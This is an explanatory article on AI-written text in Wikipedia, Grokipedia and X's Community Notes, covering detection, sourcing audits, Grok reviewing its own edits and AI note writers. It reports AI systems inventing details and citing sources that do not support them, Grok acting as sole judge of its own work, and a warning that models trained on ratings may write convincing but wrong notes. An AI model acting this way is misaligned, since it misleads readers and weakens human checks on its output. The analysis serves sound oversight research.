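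AI-written websites give Wikipedia editors more sources to be wary of. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. The count doesn't show how many of the cited statements were false, or how many originally came from Wikipedia. But an editor who cites one of these sites may be relying on text that no person checked.

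### From catchphrases to a ban

AI text reached Wikipedia soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2023 a group of volunteers, including Ellia Lebleu, founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find it and repair the damage. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, they began after noticing unnatural writing in some articles. They produced similar text with ChatGPT and collected phrases it often used so that they could search for them.

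In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of how many new articles contained AI-generated text. They ran AI detectors on articles created in August 2024, after setting the detectors to flag only 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged more than 5 percent of the new English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality than other new articles, and often promoted their subjects or took sides on controversial topics.

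The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, raised serious concerns about the reliability of these figures, though it noted that they might reassure anyone who had feared that ChatGPT would overrun the site. False alarms alone don't explain the result, because a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about ten wrong flags in 1,000 new articles, leaving 40 or more correct ones. The true share could also be higher than 5 percent, because the detectors would have missed some AI text.

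Wikipedia editors normally discuss a disputed article for about a week before deciding whether to delete it. This was too slow for AI-generated articles, and it took a lot of effort for text a model can write in a minute. In August 2025 editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an article without that discussion if it has clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references that don't exist or a chatbot's reply to the person who requested the text. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who explained that people who can generate bogus content quickly are a problem for a site that can't delete it just as quickly.

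A broader guideline followed on 24 November 2025. It said that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it still let them add AI text to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors adopted a guideline against using models to write or rewrite any article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI text had been overwhelming the people who handled them.

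Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copy-edits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds nothing new. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions of Wikipedia, under separate rules. The guideline warns that even a copy-edit can change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

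### Real sources that don't support the text

By 2026, as well as searching for catchphrases, volunteers were going through edit histories and checking whether sources supported the claims attached to them, because AI text often cites a real source and misdescribes it. 林 (2026) describes this work in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, which summarises an interview that Lebleu gave to IEEE Spectrum that October. An AI-written passage about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, cited real German and French sources that were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

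Wiki Education found the same fault when it audited articles by people in its own programmes. Its staff had noticed more text with typical signs of AI, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Ross ran all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram, which flagged 178 of them, or 5.8 percent.

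Ross's team expected style to matter little if the facts were right, since other editors could tidy the writing. But according to a summary by Takapapatapaka, a reader on the discussion site Lemmy, more than 66 percent of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited sources didn't contain the information in the text. Only 7 percent cited sources that didn't exist.

An editor can find an invented source with a quick search, but to find a claim that its cited source doesn't support, someone has to get the source and read it. If each of the 178 articles had 15 citations and each citation took five minutes to check, checking them all would take more than 220 hours. Removing a bad article from Wikipedia is as easy as it was before, but finding out that it is bad now takes far more work than writing it.

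Repairing the articles also took Wiki Education's staff a lot of time. According to hapticpaper's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), they moved some articles back to their authors' private drafting areas, cut others down to a few reliable sentences, and recommended deleting some of the rest.

A claim can fail verification and still be true. Ross says that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular fact to a particular source. Readers might reasonably care more about the fact, but other editors depend on the source. If someone later changes a date in an AI-written article and the cited source doesn't give one, an editor who checks it can't tell which version was right.

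The audit would have been more informative if it had also checked some of the 2,900 articles that Pangram didn't flag. Students misread sources without AI too, so without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the 66 percent was due to the models. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, found a verification failure every time Pangram flagged a student's work. But a teacher who has seen a flag probably checks that work more carefully than the rest.

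The audit helps explain why editors chose a ban. Before the ban, a volunteer who suspected AI text had to show what was wrong with it, one citation at a time. Now the contributor is at fault for using a model at all. But the rule also excludes careful people who check every sentence a model gives them. Requiring contributors to quote the passage that supports each new claim would address unsupported claims more directly and would apply to everyone, but it would also make editing slower for the honest newcomers Wikipedia needs.

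### The limits of AI detectors

How well a ban on AI text works depends on how reliably editors can identify such text. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, the project's handbook, cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-written about 90 percent of the time. It warns that if one of these experts tags ten pages as AI-written, they will probably be wrong about one.

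That estimate holds only if half of the pages are AI-written. If just 50 in 1,000 are, an expert with 90 percent accuracy will correctly tag 45 of them but also wrongly tag 95 human-written pages, so about two tags in three will be mistaken. Editors can reduce the share of mistaken tags by checking only pages that already seem suspicious, such as those by a user who has posted AI text before.

Software may do better. When Wiki Education ran several years of old student work through Pangram, Pangram flagged nothing from before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that it rarely mistakes student writing from that period for AI text, but people who read a lot of AI text may have started to write more like it. The test also can't measure how much AI text Pangram misses. 林 notes that rewording, formatting and unfamiliar models can affect detectors.

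Even when a detector correctly flags AI text, the person whose work was flagged may not have added it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, traced some flags on students' work to AI text that was already in the Wikipedia articles they were editing. A revision history would show who added the text, but a detector that checks only the finished text can't distinguish a student's writing from an earlier editor's.

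Wikipedia's rules take these problems into account. A high detector score isn't enough for speedy deletion. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models says that some people naturally write like a model, and that editors need more than stylistic evidence to impose sanctions. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, editors should also consider whether the text meets the site's content policies and look at the author's recent edits. So editors enforcing the ban often have to check the sources anyway.

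### AI as an editor's assistant

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, doesn't trust AI to edit articles directly. He says newer models hallucinate less but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Grokipedia's developers have taken the opposite view and let AI write the whole encyclopedia.

It is also unclear whether AI systems can improve the way Wikipedia did. In *It took me years to write it*, a blog post about the repeated experiment, Magnus recalls a talk in which Jim Hendler compared the early panic about Wikipedia with the current one about AI. People came to accept Wikipedia partly because its editors changed their practices to address some of the complaints. Magnus points out that ChatGPT doesn't have a culture and practices in the way Wikipedia does, and leaves open whether technical improvements could do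 a similar job.

The case for using AI to check articles is stronger than the case for using it to write them. A model can check a citation by comparing the sentence with its source, without relying on what it learned about the subject in training. If it wrongly reports a mismatch, an editor loses a few minutes reading the source, whereas an unsupported sentence written by a model may stay in the article for years. German Wikipedia's rules, which heise also describes, ban AI-written articles but explicitly allow AI-assisted error detection.

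One volunteer has built an AI tool that looks for claims that don't match their sources. Lebleu says that it still makes mistakes, so editors have to read the sources themselves before acting on its reports. A citation the tool doesn't flag may also be wrong.

Replacing a weak source is harder than identifying one. University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes a test of SIDE, an AI system that identifies weak citations and suggests replacements. Wikipedia users were twice as likely to prefer neither the old reference nor SIDE's suggestion as they were to prefer the suggestion, which left them to find a source themselves. Wunsch has noticed that chatbots favour free websites over authoritative books and paywalled research. If the only good source for the Ostley Bridge is an undigitised newspaper from 1889, someone will have to find it in a library.

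## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written and corrected by AI

Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes the articles in the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and decides how to correct them. Musk launched the site on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. It opened with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. Readers can suggest changes but can't edit articles directly, as they can on Wikipedia.

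### From a reader's suggestion to a changed article

Suppose Grokipedia says that the Ostley Bridge opened in 1887. The retired engineer highlights the date, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, an article from the technology site The Verge, the form asks for a summary of the change and has optional space for new wording and sources. The suggestion stays in a queue, marked "in review", until Grok approves or rejects it and writes an explanation. Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes.

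If Grok rejects the change, the engineer can send a better source, but Grok will review that too. On Wikipedia, the engineer could take the 1889 newspaper report to the talk page and try to persuade other people.

Somebody also has to notice the error, and few people were looking at minor pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 contributors had made by 24 November 2025. The suggestions covered 4,730 pages, about half a percent of the encyclopedia. The pages with the most contributors included those on Adolf Hitler, climate change, and Musk and his companies. The first month may not be typical, particularly because xAI seems to have restricted the suggestion form for part of it.

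### Grok's suggestions to itself

Grok also suggests changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed the suggestions from Grokipedia's first months. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those made by people.

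The two rates are close, so Grok doesn't appear to favour its own suggestions. But a reviewer who rejected a third of suggestions at random would have produced almost the same rates, so they don't show that Grok's decisions were good. CJR doesn't report how many of the decisions were right.

It does give two examples. When the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with a Fox News host, Grok suggested adding this to her article, then rejected the idea because it would "dilute focus on notable events". Many human editors would have agreed. In the other example, on 31 January 2026, a day after the release of a batch of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, but the new batch mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't say whether Grok approved the addition, but the example shows why the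 second step matters. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check the files, not just judge the suggestion's tone or importance.

### Five months without corrections

*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, one of the two researchers noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks. Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they suggested an update that nobody could dispute, that Musk's company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion stayed in review too.

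To find out how far the problem extended, the researchers needed a list of pages that people read. Grokipedia doesn't publish one, but its search box suggests the most-viewed pages whose titles contain a given word. The researchers entered the 10,000 most common title words and obtained over 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 had at least one suggested edit. These pages had 225,496 suggestions in total, and Grok had not ruled on any of them in the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, it had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and none submitted later. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text.

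In the early months, the median decision took about three minutes, and before the freeze Grok approved 76.5 percent of suggestions tagged as factual updates. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. People had submitted only about 216 a week since April, or roughly 3,000 in total, so most of the 13,002 were probably already waiting when the decisions stopped, a backlog that the three-minute median does not reflect.

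DiResta and Robertson also found that the log now listed some approved suggestions as rejected. On 14 March xAI appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once. Each suggestion is attached to the passage that the reader highlighted, and where the rewrite had removed that passage, the log showed the approved suggestion as a rejection with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's earlier copy of the log showed ten approved suggestions from launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them later appeared as rejections, although the article seemed to include the changes. An outsider without the earlier copy would have had little chance of noticing. The 76.5 percent figure is also uncertain, because if it counts relabelled approvals as rejections, the true approval rate is higher.

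The audit attributes 57.8 percent of suggestions to Grok, while the Tow Center puts its share at more than three-quarters. Neither source explains the difference, but the Tow Center's figure, which came from a live feed of edits that xAI removed in early 2026, seems to describe the period when Grok was most active. The audit covers the whole period from launch to August, including the early weeks before Grok's activity surged and the months after April, when only people made suggestions.

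The dates probably aren't the whole explanation. Leaving out the roughly 3,000 suggestions made after April raises Grok's share by less than one percentage point. Also leaving out 13,116 more, the number Hadad and colleagues found in the first month, raises it to 62 percent at most. The choice of pages may matter more, because the audit found its pages through a search box that favours popular ones, where people may concentrate their suggestions.

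Updates resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). A Turkish report from 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), adds that Grok had begun to recheck some articles and process readers' suggestions again. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit since, so it is unclear how many of the 13,002 suggestions have been answered.

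### Two articles about Bill Adair

Bill Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. Grokipedia has two articles about him. According to the first, he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before turning to journalism. That baseball career belonged to a different Bill Adair, who died in 2002.

The second article is about the journalist alone. It is labeled "fact-checked by Grok", but Adair found 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Grok seems to have invented seven of them, including an award from Manhattan College. The article also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, which would have had about four at the same error rate.

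Other errors come from the sources. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, reviewed the first version of Grokipedia's article about him. In *Grokipedia*, he traced several inaccuracies to bad sources and complained that the system doesn't use human judgement to question them.

A reader's suggestion works much better for some of these faults than for others:

| Fault | Example | Can a suggestion fix it? |
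|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | No mention of SpaceX's share sale | Yes, when Grok is processing suggestions |
| Invented detail | The award from Manhattan College | Yes, if Grok accepts that nothing supports it |
| Claim from a bad source | Several statements about Sanger | Only if Grok prefers the reader's source |
| Repetition | The rating scale, explained eight times | With difficulty, since each passage may be accurate |
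| Two people merged | The baseball-playing journalist | Probably not with a single suggestion |

As with a fabricated quotation, no document is likely to prove the award false, so Grok would have to remove the claim simply because it lacks a source.

The merged article, which treats two men named Bill Adair as one, is harder to correct one passage at a time. Many of its sentences are true of one man or the other, so a reader who questioned the claim that Adair hit 20 home runs in one season might be shown a good source for it. To fix the article, somebody has to decide which man it is about and remove everything about the other. A Wikipedia editor could do that in one edit, but on Grokipedia it might take dozens of suggestions. If Grok approved only half of them, the article could become more confusing.

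This is one person's count, and a professional fact-checker reading about his own life will notice more errors than most readers would. In Grokipedia's favor, Adair argues that it adds context Wikipedia often lacks, and that his Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. A count of errors doesn't include faults of omission like that one.

### Sourcing compared with Wikipedia

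Much of Grokipedia was initially copied from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56 percent of Grokipedia's articles carried Wikipedia's licence and that these were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports that later versions seem to depend less directly on Wikipedia's text.

Hadad and colleagues found that Grok more often rewrote articles with many references and recent reverts, and more often copied the most popular ones without rewriting them. Grok was therefore more likely to replace wording that people had argued over, possibly including wording they had already corrected.

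PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia articles that differed from Wikipedia's and found that the new material lacked references, wasn't supported by the references it cited, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but *What did Elon change?* found that a smaller share of them were reliable. Grokipedia relies more heavily than Wikipedia on academic and government sources, but also on user-generated content.

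The gap is widest on disputed subjects, according to the review of earlier research in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026). DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes figures from Mantzarlis for articles on controversial topics. On Grokipedia, 85.3 percent of these articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53 percent on Wikipedia. For blacklisted sources, the figures were nearly 22 percent and 2 percent.

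The first comparison is weaker than it looks, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If 53 percent of articles cite an unreliable source, doubling the number of citations would raise that to about 78 percent, even if each citation were no more likely to be unreliable. The same doubling would raise the share of articles citing a blacklisted source only from 2 to 4 percent, so the larger number of citations can't explain the 22 percent figure.

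*What did Elon change?* also used a set of website reliability scores separate from the lists that Wikipedia's editors drew up, and Grokipedia did worse overall. Musk might also object to the lists because he disputes those editors' judgement, which is a fair point about some political outlets. Grok can also fill a long article about a person who has had little coverage with what that person says about himself, a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A writer in the British magazine Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in the Grokipedia article about him led to his own website, compared with three of 29 on Wikipedia.

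### Grokipedia as a source for AI assistants

Errors in Grokipedia also reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, 70 times as many. During the freeze, an assistant that relied on Grokipedia's article about SpaceX would have used a text that didn't mention that the company had gone public.

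Programs may also make up much of Grokipedia's direct audience. The site's counter recorded over 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama in about nine months, or some 9 million a month. Yet Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put visits to the entire site at 6.7 million in June 2026. Either that estimate is far too low or many of the views are automated requests. If many are automated, Grokipedia has far fewer readers who might report an error than its view counts suggest.

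### One model as author and judge

The best argument for Grokipedia's design is speed. A reader with a good source could get an answer in minutes, without learning Wikipedia's rules or arguing with a stranger. A model can also review the millions of articles that no volunteer watches. The review is more than a formality, since Grok has rejected about a third of its own suggestions.

But the three minutes cover only the decision, after someone has noticed the error and reported it. Grok is also likely to miss some of its own mistakes when it reviews its work, since even models from different companies share many errors.

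Evidence on political slant supports the same conclusion. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a program to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a politician's biography supports conservatives or liberals. The program gave very different scores to two accounts of Ohio governor Mike DeWine signing an abortion law. Wikipedia only reported the signing, while Grokipedia first called DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

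In February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans scored on average 0.126 further to the right than Wikipedia's, on a scale from −1 to 1. In November, the difference for the same people was 0.125. Democrats' biographies showed almost no average shift on either date. The March rewrite and the later restart had therefore barely changed the average slant. A reader could ask Grok to delete the phrase about DeWine, but correcting a slant across hundreds of biographies would require changing the model or its instructions.

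The program can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views at length, so some of the shift may be harmless. The results also count against the simplest suspicion about Musk, that Grokipedia favors his political side. Grokipedia moved the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left, and the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily showed no clear extra shift. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

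Musk's control of the process is a more serious weakness. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) made this criticism a week after the launch, and the freeze supported it. Wikipedia's volunteers can lose interest too, but they are unlikely to all stop on the same day. During the freeze, Grokipedia's contributors could only keep filling in the form. Thirteen of them had made 42.6 percent of all human suggestions. One frequent contributor wrote in June that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

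The unstable log would be easier to fix than the shared blind spots or the dependence on one owner. xAI could keep each decision as Grok first made it and record separately that a later rewrite had removed the passage. Researchers could then check a sample of past decisions against outside sources and measure how often Grok approves a false change or rejects a true one.

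## Community Notes: crowd ratings and AI-written corrections

On Grokipedia, Grok writes the articles and decides which changes to accept. On X, Musk's social network, Grok and other models may write corrections to misleading posts, but people decide which corrections appear.

### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Suppose a popular post claims that repairs to the Ostley Bridge cost £40 million, when they cost £14 million. A volunteer contributor writes a short note with the right figure and a link to the council's accounts. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept to the site's rules. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Unlike a newspaper, which can ignore a request for a correction, X displays the note beneath the post for everyone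 if it scores well enough, whether or not the post's author agrees with it.

If X simply counted votes, whichever political side had more raters could approve the notes it liked and bury the rest. During the early pilot, called Birdwatch, a note needed 84 percent of its ratings to be helpful, and outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could still abuse the rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a "bridging" algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating as

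predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program has no data on raters' politics. It finds the numbers that best fit everyone's ratings, so raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint numbers. In practice, raters with negative viewpoint numbers are mostly on the left, and those with positive ones are mostly on the right.

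*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for displaying a note as a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The program also penalises large values to limit the influence of a few odd ratings. It penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so when politics can explain a note's ratings, the program mostly attributes them to viewpoint rather than helpfulness.

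### Why thirty supporters can fail and twelve succeed

Suppose two contributors write notes on the bridge post. Both give the correct figure of £14 million, but the first also calls the post's author a liar. The first note gets thirty ratings, all from people with a viewpoint of +1. The second gets twelve, six from people with a viewpoint of +1 and six from people with a viewpoint of −1. Every rating is "helpful". For simplicity, assume the overall mean plus leniency is 0.2 for every rater. Each rating is then 0.8 higher than the program would predict for an average note.

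Everyone who rated the first note shares a viewpoint, so either the note's helpfulness or its viewpoint could explain the extra 0.8. The program penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so it attributes five-sixths of what it explains to viewpoint. With penalties of the size that Laprevotte calculates for the current system, the note gets a helpfulness of 0.13 and a viewpoint of 0.64, and fails both conditions. More praise from the same side wouldn't make it pass, because its helpfulness can't rise above 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13.

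For the second note, any viewpoint other than zero would predict higher ratings from one side than from the other, which didn't happen. Helpfulness has to explain the ratings alone. The penalty on it works like about nine extra ratings from people who found the note merely average, so the score is 0.8 × 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or 0.46, and X displays the note. With only six of its twelve ratings, the note would have scored 0.32 and had to wait for more. (The example holds the raters' numbers fixed. The real system re-estimates them every hour.)

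Both notes gave the same true figure, so the algorithm chose the one with broader support. This favours neutral wording, but it also lets one side block a true note by refusing to accept it. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a baseless claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. Raters approved the note in about three hours. An account called Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its approved status.

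### Accuracy, delay and the effect on reposts

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) on X's own Community Notes team, cites a study in which medical professionals checked notes on the vaccines and found 97 percent entirely accurate. Many authoritative sources cover vaccines, so the figure may be lower for notes on war footage or local politics.

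Laprevotte reports that X displays 9 percent of Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Lack of ratings is a large part of the reason most notes never appear. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every main condition except the helpfulness score, and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. But 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

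Notes have a substantial effect once they appear. Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned Twitter users to see notes or not. Those who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts. Delays in the data put some users in the wrong group, so the true effect was probably larger. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared posts that received a note with weighted combinations of other posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared. Reposts fell by 46 percent afterward, according to Miller and colleagues. This comparison also captures indirect effects, since each person who decides against reposting keeps the post from some of their followers. Miller and colleagues cite another study in which notes roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted their misleading posts.

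These percentages apply only to what happens after the note appears. Suppose the bridge post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, 500 of them in the first four hours, 250 in the next four, and so on, halving each time. A note that cuts later reposts by 46 percent would prevent 230 if it appeared after four hours, 115 after eight, and only seven after a day.

On X, about 80 percent of a post's engagement typically happens before its note appears. If that holds for reposts, a note that prevents 46 percent of later reposts prevents about 9 percent of the post's total reposts (0.46 × 0.20). Laprevotte also cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never get a displayed one. If all these posts were equally popular, notes would prevent less than 1 percent of their combined reposts (0.09 × 0.09). Displayed notes may be more common on popular posts, which would raise the figure,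 but the estimate is consistent with research that found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

Meta has copied the system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and dropped its outside fact-checkers in the United States. Contributors to Meta's version must include a link and can't add notes to advertisements, according to *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions. Laprevotte, citing a March 2026 assessment by the board, reports that Meta published only 6 percent of proposed notes and that the system was still too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. Researchers can't examine Meta's version as closely as X's. Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* points out that Meta and TikTok adopted the idea without being as open about data as X.

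### AI writers and human judges

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several universities and X proposed that people and models both write notes but only people rate them. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them. Models could quickly research and write notes on a huge number of posts, while people would be better at handling breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on context.

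X opened the programme to AI writers in July 2025 and admitted the first that September. Anyone can apply to run one. Miller and colleagues describe three tests, which X applies to an AI writer's 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links. At least 98 percent must get past a program that looks for harassment and abuse. Another program predicts how raters would respond, and enough of the notes must score about as well as notes X has displayed. None of the tests checks whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 had published notes by June 2026, and 19 of those were still active.

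X labels AI-written notes for raters but scores them with the same algorithm as human-written notes. An AI writer's daily limit depends on its score, which is the number of its notes that were displayed minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with a score of 10 percent may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may publish 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the writer's limit falls to two a day.

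AI writers took over much of the note writing within a year. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* reports that their share of displayed notes averaged 11 percent in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent (Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*). By June, a single system built by X's team, the Community Writer, was producing 52 percent.

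The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes, and other programs reject drafts that raters probably wouldn't like. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The Community Writer is fast. On posts where it and someone else both proposed notes, its note came first 60 percent of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Its displayed notes received 55 percent of all views of displayed notes, which works out to about 13 percent more views per note than other writers' notes. That gain is modest and could come from choosing more popular posts rather than from speed. A note drafted quickly still has to wait for ratings before it can be displayed, and Miller and colleagues don't report how long the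 Community Writer's notes take to appear.

### Whether AI notes do better

Three studies compare how often X displayed AI and human notes, and they disagree.

| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | Less than half the AI rate |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

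R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compare Community Notes from across the platform. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write about any post, including those few raters will see. This difference alone could give AI notes a higher success rate.

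Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same group of posts. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, because X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

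To reduce this effect, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a given post. AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. Individual ratings also favoured AI notes, by about ten percentage points among politically centrist raters and by less among those nearer the extremes, especially on the right. The result seems solid for this AI writer, but others may do better or worse.

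R Street also reports that 88.8 percent of AI notes that got a verdict were rated helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. This measure leaves out the many notes that never get a verdict. It would also overstate the quality of a writer's notes if the writer deletes weak ones before raters can reject them, as the Community Writer now does.

### Whether raters would notice a persuasive mistake

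Li and colleagues warned that a model trained to earn high ratings might learn to write notes that are convincing but wrong. X has since given one of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok roughly this kind of extra training, based on what people found helpful in past notes. Most of the programs that filter the Community Writer's drafts also predict raters' reactions.

None of these studies had experts check a sample of AI notes for accuracy, as the medical professionals did with the vaccine notes. The nearest evidence comes from Li and Bakker's experiment, in which raters tagged their reasons for criticising notes. They tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 against 22.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance). But a persuasive falsehood would also fool the raters, so their tags can't rule out such falsehoods in AI notes.

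Raters were also more likely to praise the AI notes' sources, and the sites the AI writer cited scored higher on independent lists of reliable outlets. But a page on a reliable site may not support the note, as Wiki Education found with citations on Wikipedia. A rater would have to open the link to catch this. When a post includes images or video, the Community Writer compares screenshots of the post and the source, which should catch some mismatches.

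Raters did notice one fault, unnecessary correction. They marked AI notes as not needed in 36.6 percent of critical ratings, compared with 25.7 percent for human notes, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Human raters are a more independent check on Grok than Grok itself, but only if they don't ask Grok for the answer. Some contributors already use Grok as a source. In Li and Bakker's experiment, 2.6 percent of the human notes linked to Grok's page on X. If raters also rely on Grok, they may accept a false note because Grok repeats the mistake that it or a similar model made when writing the note.

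A wrong note can also do damage even if X never displays it. In October 2025 a proposed note claimed that an MSNBC video of large crowds at a protest in Boston dated from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the note was wrong and that X never displayed it, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted tweet on it. The rating system controls only what X displays, so it couldn't stop the screenshots from spreading. It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote the note.

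### Raters' time

Li and colleagues also warned that models could write more notes than people can rate. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and in June 2026, 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer. The Community Writer seems to have eased the pressure on raters, since its notes made up 52 percent of those displayed but received only 22 percent of all ratings.

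The saving comes partly from letting software decide what people judge. The Community Writer's first filter keeps 17 percent of the posts in the largest list of flagged posts. Before filtering, that list includes 73 percent of the posts for which X displayed a human-written note; afterwards, it includes 56 percent. People can still write notes on the posts the filter drops. But when the system deletes a note after three ratings, other raters have no chance to disagree. People must still approve every note that appears, but they have less control over which notes fail.

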